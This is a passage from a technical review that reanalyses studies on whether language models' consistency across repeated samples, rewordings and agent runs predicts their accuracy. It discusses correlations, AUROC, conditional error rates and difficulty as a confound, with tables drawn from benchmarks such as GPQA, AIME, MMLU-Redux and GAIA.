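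The likely explanation is that all six models always gave the same option number, whatever the question. Their score on each benchmark would then be the share of questions whose right answer is in that position. This is an inference from the scores, not a finding of the study. If it is right, the six models were perfectly consistent and about 24% accurate. It would also explain why the most "stubborn" models are most often wrong, a puzzle Lunardi and colleagues raise, because a model whose answer doesn't depend on the question can't do better than chance.

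Six such models could produce the negative correlation on their own. Suppose the other 19 small models were consistent on an average of 70% of questions, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and their consistency was unrelated to their accuracy. Adding six models with 24% accuracy and 100% consistency would bring the correlation to about −0.54, close to the published −0.51. Even if the correlation among the 19 were +0.5, the combined figure would still be about −0.3. The 70% and the 12 points are assumptions, but the accuracies are the published ones. So the study doesn't show that the more consistent models are less accurate among small models that actually respond to the question, and the relation among those models could even be positive.

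For the large models, the correlation mixes differences between models with differences between benchmarks. They averaged about 0.92 accuracy on SciQ and 0.70 on RACE, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst of them overall (0.87 and 0.72). About two thirds of the variance in their accuracy lies between benchmarks and less than a third between models. Lunardi and colleagues also note that consistency was especially low on RACE. Some of the +0.79 correlation therefore arises because large models are both less accurate and less consistent on RACE than on SciQ, which doesn't help in choosing between two models. A separate correlation for each benchmark would have avoided this problem.

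### The same question ten times

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times without rewording it, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They called a model's answer consistent if at least nine of the ten samples matched. They ran 12 models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and 14 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They count these as 26 models, but eight were run on both benchmarks, so there are 18 distinct models.

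| Model (MMLU-Redux) | Consistent at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.3 | Consistent at 1.0 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 70.0% | 98% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 80.5% | 94% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 82.6% | 87% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 64.5% | 50% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 48.5% | 34% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 53% | 59.0% | 11% | 42.8% |
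| Granite 3.1 2B (base) | 24% | 46.5% | 3% | 33.1% |

Pinhanez and colleagues correlate models' accuracy on the questions they answer consistently with their accuracy on all questions. Across models, this correlation was 0.70 on MMLU-Redux at temperature 0.3, but only 0.08 at 0.7 and 0.18 at 1.0. On MedQA it was 0.91, 0.81 and 0.76 at the same temperatures. A high value means that more accurate models' consistent answers are more often right, but it doesn't show whether more consistent models are more accurate. The correlation is also partly automatic, because when a model answers 98% of questions consistently, its accuracy on those questions is nearly the same as its overall accuracy.

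On MMLU-Redux at high temperature, a less consistent model can be more accurate on the questions it answers consistently. The base version of Llama 3 8B answered only 11% of questions consistently at temperature 1.0, but it got 94% of those right, compared with 83% for Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller model's 11% probably included few hard questions, while the larger model answered almost the whole test consistently.

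Still, the published tables give each model's accuracy and the share of questions it answered consistently, which is enough to test the model-level claim. At temperature 0.3, the two correlate at 0.81 on MMLU-Redux and 0.67 on MedQA. The MMLU-Redux figure excludes Granite 3.1 2B Instruct because its row is identical to that of a model four times its size at all three temperatures, probably through a copying error. These correlations are the best evidence so far for the claim, since every model answered the same questions at the same temperature.

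The support is uneven, however. The three medium-sized models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters, are far ahead of the others on consistency, and two of them are also far ahead on accuracy. Among the eight remaining small models, the correlation between consistency and accuracy on MMLU-Redux is 0.65, and it drops to 0.25 without the smallest, the Granite 2B base model. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), which used clinical questions, Gemma 2 was the most consistent model across prompt styles on every dataset and also the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%.

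At temperature 1.0 the relation looks much stronger, with correlations of 0.94 on MMLU-Redux and 0.86 on MedQA, partly because of how accuracy is measured. A model whose samples are scattered can't have many correct samples, even if its most common answer is usually right. Between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0, the base version of Llama 3 8B lost 16 points of accuracy, but the share of questions where its most common answer was right fell only from 61% to 57%. If we use that share instead of accuracy, the correlation at temperature 1.0 falls from 0.94 to 0.85 over the 11 models and from 0.92 to 0.62 over the eight small ones. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a system that votes among samples.

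### Agents that succeed or fail repeatedly

Multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that need web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The study used only the 26 τ-bench tasks with reliable marking.

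Their main measure of repeatability, outcome consistency, uses only whether a run succeeded. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks,

$$\text{outcome consistency}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2 .$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four runs have the same outcome, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a GAIA question therefore scores 1, although it would be as inconsistent as possible by majority share.

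The preprint used an earlier version of the measure, and its scores aren't comparable with the corrected ones. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a mistake in the variance formula gave zero to every task whose five outcomes weren't all the same, so the preprint's scores were in effect the share of tasks with unanimous outcomes.

Outcome consistency depends partly on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of it. The formula rescales pairwise agreement with two possible answers, which depends only on how far the success rate is from one half. By the same convexity argument as before, an agent with average accuracy $a$ must score at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is high for both very good and very bad agents. The table gives some of the GAIA results from Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

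| Accuracy on GAIA | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 73.3% | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 34.4% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The least accurate agent is as consistent as the most accurate one. Its averages match those of Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model that Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists with 20.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.76 on the airline tasks. The averages of the agent with 62.8% accuracy match those of GPT-5.5. That agent was among the least consistent of all 15 on GAIA, but Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists GPT-5.5 with 79.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.83 on the airline tasks. So a model's rank on consistency can change a great deal between kinds of task.

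Over all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency is 0.31 on GAIA and 0.43 when both benchmarks are averaged. With so few agents, neither figure is clearly different from zero. On GAIA, the correlation is about +0.60 among the seven agents above 50% accuracy and −0.54 among the eight below it. The formula predicts this pattern, because the minimum possible consistency rises as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction.

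Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. That may be true, but a small model that fails the same tasks every time would also score well on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept this explanation in a related case, where some agents were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, probably because they kept failing them.

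They also reply to the objection that a separate measure of consistency is pointless because a sufficiently capable model will be consistent anyway. They grant that this is true of a perfect model, but current agents are far from perfect, and agents with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. One agent may fail on the same tasks each time, so that its developers can fix the problem or keep it away from those tasks, while another may fail on different tasks in every run. In the GAIA results, four agents with accuracies between 30% and 35% had outcome consistencies from 0.58 to 0.73.

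### Capability as a common cause

When more consistent models are more accurate, it may be because more capable models are better at both. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) offers some evidence of this. It tested whether models judge an argument the same way when its content changes but its logical form does not. Consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 across models. But the more accurate models also tended to rank higher on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes (a rank correlation of 0.83 over 12 models). General capability could therefore explain both correlations, without consistency directly affecting accuracy.

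Training after the initial stage could have the same effect. Base models are trained only to continue text, while instruct models are trained further to follow instructions. In Pinhanez and colleagues' MMLU-Redux results at temperature 0.3, the instruct version of Llama 3 8B is consistent on 79% of questions, compared with 53% for the base version, and is about five points more accurate. Granite 3.1 8B shows a similar difference. A sample that mixes base and instruct models will therefore tend to show a positive correlation between consistency and accuracy, even if the two are unrelated within each type.

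Even if consistency and accuracy have a common cause, the bank could still use consistency to choose a model, because it only needs consistency to predict accuracy. The prediction fails when something changes consistency without changing capability. Lowering DeepSeek 7B's temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised its share of consistent answers from 34% to 74%, but its accuracy rose by only two points. A developer could make a mediocre model look like a good one by lowering its temperature.

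Looking only at wrong answers can separate the simple arithmetic link between consistency and accuracy from any deeper one. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) does something close to this when it compares methods for making a model's answers match in two languages. It sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, then tests whether one method still gives more consistent answers within these groups. The group with two wrong answers is the most informative, because two right answers to a factual question agree almost by definition, while a right answer and a wrong one disagree.

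In Pinhanez and colleagues' tables, the more accurate models also repeated a larger share of their mistakes at temperature 0.3. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the share of its wrong majority answers that were consistent is about 0.77 on MMLU-Redux and 0.53 on MedQA. So the link between consistency and accuracy across these models isn't only a result of accurate models repeating right answers. Whatever makes these models more accurate, or something that accompanies it, also makes them more likely to settle on one answer when they are wrong.

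Single answers are hardest to judge by consistency when they come from the most consistent models. Llama 3.3 70B's most common answer was wrong on about 19% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and on nearly all of these it gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten. Its high average consistency goes with high accuracy, but very few of its errors can be spotted by looking for inconsistent answers.

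## Within one model: are its consistent answers more often right?

In nearly every study that compares a single model's answers to different questions, the consistent answers are right more often than the inconsistent ones. But the size of the gap varies widely, and on a hard test almost half of a model's consistent answers can be wrong.

### 265,000 samples on two hard tests

The largest study of this kind is Ding's, from July 2026. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course each ran one of three comparisons, drawing 50 samples per question. One group compared two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini. Another compared mini with and without a request to reason step by step. The third compared mini with the full GPT-4.1. These are older models, from April 2025.

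There were 5,300 results, each made up of 50 samples. Half the results came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The other half came from AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On average, 2.5 participants ran each question under each condition.

| Group | Model | GPQA: average majority share | GPQA: majority right | GPQA: correlation | AIME: average majority share | AIME: majority right | AIME: correlation |
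|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

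The twelve item-level rank correlations between majority share and majority correctness are all positive, from 0.20 to 0.59. They stay clearly above zero whether Ding allows for chance in the choice of people or in the choice of questions.

These correlations look weaker than they are because a rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome normally can't reach 1. If no two questions have the same majority share and a fraction $p$ of the majority answers are right, the highest possible correlation is $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. This maximum is 0.87 when half the majority answers are right and 0.65 for GPT-4.1 on AIME.

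AUROC does not have this limit. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question whose majority answer is right has a higher majority share than a randomly chosen question whose majority answer is wrong, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means consistency is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and got values from 0.61 to 0.85.

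Error rates are easier to use when deciding whether to trust an answer. Ding reports how often GPQA answers were wrong when at least 80% of the samples agreed. The error rates for the remaining answers can be calculated from the other published figures, though rounding could put them off by about four percentage points.

| Model (group) | Answers with a majority share of at least 0.8 | Right among these | Right among the rest |
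|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (1) | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (1) | 67% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2) | 59% | 61% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step (2) | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (3) | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 (3) | 77% | 52% | 35% |

Consistent answers were right more often in every row, by roughly 17 to 34 percentage points. But a system that automatically accepted GPT-4.1's consistent answers would still be wrong on 48% of them.

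### Is the largest model's consistency the least informative?

GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than mini on GPQA, but slightly fewer of its majority answers were right. Its item-level correlation was also lower, by 0.15 on GPQA (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27) and 0.21 on AIME (0.12 to 0.32). Ding attributes the lower correlation to GPT-4.1 answering so many questions consistently that its majority share hardly varies. That explanation fits GPQA but not AIME, where the two models had the same average majority share. Ding chose this comparison after seeing earlier results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

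The participants also wrote their own prompts. A clear prompt could make a model both more consistent and more accurate, and that alone would produce some correlation within each condition. Because the participants hadn't recorded the exact model versions, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. The correlation was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, so the link between consistency and correctness doesn't depend on mixing prompts. With 48 questions, the difference between the two correlations is much too small to be meaningful. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent (0.89 against 0.82) and no more accurate (both 0.48).

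A small check on three Claude models from Anthropic gave a similar picture, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each.

| Model | Correlation (95% interval) | Wrong when majority share is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.57) | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.90) | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 (0.19 to 0.67) | 36% |

Opus, the largest model, was the most consistent, with a majority share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions. Its majority accuracy was 0.58, against 0.63 for Sonnet. Ding reads this as the GPT-4.1 pattern recurring in another company's models, but the accuracy gap is only two or three questions out of 48, and the intervals for the two correlations overlap. Ding also couldn't control the temperature. The check supports the item-level claim for Sonnet and Opus, but it is too small to show that Opus's consistency is a worse guide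 to whether its answers are right than Sonnet's.

The differences between tiers do matter for systems that pass a question to a larger model when a smaller one's samples disagree. In Ding's simulation of such a system, the best setting answered 36% of the questions correctly, while using mini for every question got 40%. The system sent its hardest questions to GPT-4.1, which was no better at them.

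Consistency was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. This works even when the majority answer is wrong, because the rule only has to predict which answer would be most common if sampling continued.

### Why other tests give higher or lower figures

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two older and smaller models on all of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question.

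| Majority share | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Qwen2.5-7B: majority right | Llama 3 8B: questions | Llama 3 8B: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Bahuguna's conclusion that agreement doesn't track correctness is too strong for Qwen, whose most consistent answers were right 52.5% of the time, compared with 30% for all its other answers combined. Llama's results show no link, but a single Llama answer was right only 27% of the time on a test where guessing gets 25%, and a model that barely beats guessing is a poor test of whether consistency indicates correctness. Llama's most consistent group also has only 35 questions, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 15% to 46%.

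*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports much higher figures. Althoubi ran eight open models on five tests, drawing eight samples per question. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, have a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off, so each can be tested with and without reasoning. For these two, the AUROC of agreement was between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 maths problems and between 0.81 and 0.89 on the other four tests. It was slightly higher with reasoning off.

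Guessing explains part of the difference between tests. Suppose a model knows some answers and picks evenly among the options on the rest. Some of its guesses will be right by luck, and no measure of consistency can tell these from the wrong guesses. If $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess and $a$ is the model's accuracy, it knows a fraction $s=(a-g)/(1-g)$ of the answers, and

$$\text{highest possible AUROC}=\frac{s}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-s)\,g}{a}.$$

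The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew, which can all rank above the wrong ones. The second term covers the lucky guesses, which rank above a wrong answer only half the time. In Althoubi's example, Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, so more than half of its right answers would be lucky guesses and its AUROC could be at most 0.735. The observed AUROC was 0.605, which is less poor against a maximum of 0.735 than against the usual maximum of 1.

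But guessing doesn't explain GPT-4.1's result. With 48% of its majority answers right, the same formula allows an AUROC of 0.82, whereas its correlation of 0.20 corresponds to about 0.62. The likelier reason is that GPT-4.1 gives many of its wrong answers very consistently.

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training a model on its own majority answers, reports older figures that are also much higher than Ding's. It measures the link between votes and correctness in Llama 3 8B using Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1. This statistic compares how often pairs of answers are in the same order on votes and on correctness with how often they are in opposite orders.

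| Test | Somers' D | Accuracy of the model before training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.80 | 41.2% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.68 | 14.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.92 | 11.6% |

These values aren't comparable with Ding's because Prasad and colleagues included both the most common and the least common answer to every question. An answer with one vote out of eight is usually wrong, so it is easy to tell from a winning answer. Somers' D would therefore be well above zero even if the size of the winner's majority were unrelated to whether the winner was right. The value also depends on the number of samples. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.39 with two samples to 0.89 with 16.

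Easier tests could still give higher figures for a real reason. On an easy test, the model's most frequent answer is wrong on few questions, so nearly all of its consistent answers are right and its errors fall mostly among the inconsistent ones. GPQA is the opposite case, because experts wrote its wrong options to be plausible. The drop from GSM8K to MATH fits this explanation.

ZebraLogic doesn't fit, because the model solved the fewest of these puzzles and yet they gave the highest value. The form of the answer probably explains it. An answer to a ZebraLogic puzzle is a whole grid of names and attributes, so two samples rarely contain exactly the same mistakes, and a grid that comes up repeatedly is probably right. Ding's results agree. The models did worse on AIME than on GPQA in all six rows, but the correlation was higher on AIME in all six. With a thousand possible answers instead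 of four, wrong samples have more room to differ. (Whether difficulty explains the link between consistency and correctness in the first place is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

On some tests, consistency should be a sign of error. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. With 25 samples per question, the models' majority answers were right on only 9% to 29% of the questions, while random guessing would average 50%. The paper reports no question-by-question correlation between consistency and correctness, but with only two possible answers, scores this low suggest that it would be negative for most of the five models.

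### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions and found that 60% of all wrong answers were consistent. This seems to contradict the claim that a model's consistent answers are more often right. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions for each kind of change. They counted an answer as consistent if the answers to the original and the three versions scored at least 0.8 on an entropy-based measure of agreement.

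The 60% is the share of wrong answers that are consistent. A user who sees a consistent answer needs to know the share of consistent answers that are wrong. A hypothetical set of 1,000 answers shows how much the two can differ.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 846 | 54 | 900 |
| Inconsistent | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Of the 90 wrong answers, 54 (60%) are consistent. Those 54 make up only 6% of the 900 consistent answers, whereas 36% of the inconsistent answers are wrong. In this example, consistent answers are therefore more likely to be right than inconsistent ones, even though most of the wrong answers are consistent.

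Whether 60% is high or low depends on what share of all answers is consistent. If consistency were unrelated to correctness, 90% of the errors in the table would be consistent, because 90% of all answers are. A figure below 90% supports the claim that a model's consistent answers are more often right, and only a figure above 90% would count against it.

The real counts are close to the invented ones. Of 23,170 answers, 20,792 were consistent, and 1,213 (5.8%) of those were wrong. Of the 2,378 inconsistent answers, 801 (33.7%) were wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova acknowledge that consistency is informative, and calculate that keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by about a third. But they warn that someone who checks only the inconsistent answers will miss 60% of the mistakes.

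The same calculation for GPT-4.1, using Ding's figures, gives a useful comparison.

| | GPT-4.1, GPQA (repeated samples) | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance (changed questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overall | 52% | 9% |
| Consistent overall | 77% | 90% |
| Consistent, if wrong | 71% | 60% |
| Wrong, if consistent | 48% | 6% |
| Wrong, if inconsistent | 65% | 34% |

The share of errors that are consistent is similar in the two columns, but a consistent answer is eight times as likely to be wrong in the first column, mostly because the overall error rate is higher there. A result like "60% of errors are consistent" is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust a consistent answer unless the overall error rate is also reported.

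The finance results are less solid than the total of 23,170 answers suggests. The answers come from only 800 questions, which the experimenters reused for the different kinds of change and for several experimental set-ups, so one recurring mistake can count many times. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also present their finding as robust because the share of answers that are both consistent and wrong hardly changes with the cutoff. For multiple-choice questions, this is partly a result of the scale itself. Four answers can score only 1 (all the same), 0.59 (three the same), 0.5, 0.25 or 0, so every cutoff from 0.6 to 1 selects the same answers.

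### Why a model repeats a wrong answer

The argument for majority voting assumes that a model's wrong answers are more scattered than its right ones. Repeated samples from a single model can show whether this is true, which comparisons between different models couldn't.

Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong samples from the same model on the same question match. On GPQA it was 0.65 for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and 0.77 with it, while an even spread over three wrong options would give 0.33. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, the figures were 0.14 and 0.26. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons, and still did so when Althoubi looked only at questions the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. This probably helps explain why agreement was a slightly better guide to correctness with reasoning off.

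Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found similar clustering in maths, using 200 samples per problem. Where the majority answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong samples on MATH, depending on the model, and 20% to 63% on AIME. Including only these problems exaggerates the clustering somewhat. Althoubi's measure avoids this by including every problem with at least two wrong samples.

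The simplest explanation is that on each question the model has a fixed preference for a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested this with Ding's data. For each result with a wrong majority, they used other people's results on the same question to estimate how often the model picks each answer. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the real majority share on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

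The shortfall probably comes from the participants' different prompts. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran five newer open models with one fixed prompt, the simulation reproduced all of the agreement. This is expected, because repeated samples with the same prompt are independent draws from the same probabilities.

Prompts changed the answers in Ding's data. When two people ran GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA question, the majority answer differed in 40% of cases, and it still differed in 17% of cases where at least 98% of the samples agreed. Changing the temperature has much less effect. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 on mostly yes-or-no questions, the majority answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. A model may therefore answer consistently only for one wording of a question, and sampling that wording again won't reveal this.

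One cause of a fixed preference for a wrong answer is a misconception learned from training data. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took trivia questions that DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet had got wrong and drew three more answers to each. All three answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. The repeated mistakes included false claims about a boxer and the origin of the ambulance. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made the same mistakes whatever the phrasing or language of the prompt. But very different prompts that relied on the same fact often gave conflicting results. Rewording a question may therefore fail to expose a misconception that a different kind of question would expose.

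Different companies' models also share mistakes. Ding looked at GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Haiku on 10 of 15 such questions, and as Sonnet on 10 of 14. They would match on about a third by chance, even allowing for each model's preference for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 matched Opus on 6 of 12, which could be luck. The cause is probably something the models have in common, such as similar training data, or a flaw in the question.

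A preference for certain answer positions is another cause. Ding sampled each of 48 GPQA questions 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. A model choosing by content would pick the same answer in every order, even when its letter changed. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, wherever the right answer was. Some of their apparent confidence therefore came from the layout of the question.

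Shuffling also cut mini's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29 and GPT-4.1's from 0.46 to 0.39. Ding treats the drop as further evidence of position habits, but a habit of avoiding D doesn't explain it, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle and a random shuffle keeps them evenly spread on average. With so few questions, chance may account for some of the drop.

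Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested models on questions with no right answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had each model respond to every string with A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with Cohen's κ as high as 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Because κ accounts for how often each model picks each letter, a shared preference for one letter can't explain this result. The models must have responded in similar ways to the strings themselves, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them.

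The experiment measured agreement between models, so it doesn't show how often one model would repeat its own choice. But it does show that models can lean towards an option for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If a model did this on a question it couldn't answer, its samples would agree and it would look confident.

Finally, some of these repeated errors may be right answers marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Ding suspects that a minority of GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong key. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got the same six of 46 shared questions wrong, and on one of them every model answered D where the key has B. Faulty keys could account for only part of GPT-4.1's errors, though. Even if all six keys were wrong and GPT-4.1 had consistently given the right answer to those questions, the error rate among its consistent answers would still be about 31%, down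 from 48%.

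## Does question difficulty explain the link?

A model's consistent answers could be right more often than its inconsistent ones simply because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model answers 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. It is consistent on 54 of the easy questions, and 90% of its easy answers are right, whether or not they are consistent. It is consistent on only 10 of the hard questions, and 30% of its hard answers are right, again regardless of consistency.

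| | Consistent | Right among these | Inconsistent | Right among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54 | 90% | 6 | 90% |
| Hard | 10 | 30% | 30 | 30% |
| All | 64 | 81% | 36 | 40% |

Over the whole test, consistent answers are right 81% of the time and inconsistent answers 40%. That gap is wider than any Ding found on GPQA, yet within each difficulty level, consistent answers are right no more often than inconsistent ones. The gap arises because most consistent answers are to easy questions and most inconsistent ones are to hard questions. Pooling models R and S produced a misleading gap in the same way, but there the groups were models rather than difficulty levels. In the covariance split, the gap here belongs to the between-question part.

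Whether this is a problem depends on what someone wants from consistency. If the model keeps answering the same mix of questions, the figures of 81% and 40% are accurate predictions. It doesn't matter that consistency predicts accuracy by reflecting difficulty, because users usually can't tell in advance which questions are easy, and consistency is a way of finding out.

The figures mislead when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. With 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones, and the same model behavior, consistent answers would be right 58% of the time and inconsistent ones 32%. On a test of only hard questions, both would be right 30% of the time. A firm that measured 81% accuracy for consistent answers on an ordinary benchmark would greatly overestimate their reliability if it then accepted every consistent answer to its hardest queries.

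In this example, consistency also adds no information beyond difficulty. Someone who already knew which questions were hard would learn nothing more by sampling the model again. The idea that consistency lets a model "know when it doesn't know" seems to require more, because it suggests that the samples reveal something about this model's answer, and not just that the question would be hard for any model.

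### Models are less consistent where other models fail

The example assumes that models answer hard questions less consistently. Bao and colleagues tested this on two sets of 500 maths problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. They defined a problem's difficulty for a given model as the share of seven other models that got it wrong. They compared this with the model's inconsistency, defined as one minus its pairwise agreement over seven rewordings of the problem.

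The rank correlation averaged 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC. It was similar across the four models with complete data, ranging from 0.47 to 0.59. It was lower but still positive, from 0.24 to 0.48, on tasks testing general knowledge, logical deduction and reading comprehension. Those tests used only three models, so the difficulty scores for each model came from just the other two.

When a model gets a problem right but its answer changes with the wording, other models are more likely to fail on that problem. Bao and colleagues found that, among problems the model got right, its inconsistency correlated with other models' errors at 0.42 on HARP and 0.55 on E2H-AMC. The link therefore doesn't arise only because inconsistency goes with the model's own errors, which other models tend to share. Among problems the model got wrong, the correlation was only 0.18. Such problems are mostly hard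 for the other models too, which leaves less variation to detect.

Oddly, these results measure the model's correctness on the original wording and its consistency on the rewordings alone. In one example, Qwen3-8B answered an easy algebra problem wrongly in its original form and correctly in all seven rewordings. Bao and colleagues present this as an incorrect answer with perfect consistency, but a vote over the rewordings would have been right.

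The length of a model's solution indicated difficulty about as well as consistency did, with correlations of 0.57 on HARP and 0.49 on E2H-AMC. Models write more when a problem is hard, but length alone doesn't show that a model has insight into its own mistakes.

The distinction matters for systems that pass a question to a stronger model when a weaker one gives inconsistent answers. If the question is hard for every model, the stronger one may do no better, as happened in Ding's simulation. Bao and colleagues sorted 200 E2H-AMC problems into four bands and compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4.

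| Band | Problems | Small models right | GPT-5.4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 33 | 0% | 33% |
| Hard | 35 | 23% | 69% |
| Easy | 37 | 61% | 92% |
| Easiest | 95 | 100% | 94% |

The stronger model helped most in the second-hardest band. Bao and colleagues therefore tried sending only the problems with intermediate consistency, this time to GPT-5.5. The gain over the best alternative was under one percentage point in three of four settings and 4.4 points in the other. The best alternative was choosing problems at random in three of the four settings.

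None of this shows whether consistency still predicts correctness once difficulty is fixed. A rough estimate is possible with the formula for a partial correlation, which measures the relation between two quantities after removing what a third predicts about each. With $c$ for consistency, $y$ for correctness and $d$ for difficulty,

$$r_{cy\cdot d}=\frac{r_{cy}-r_{cd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}} .$$

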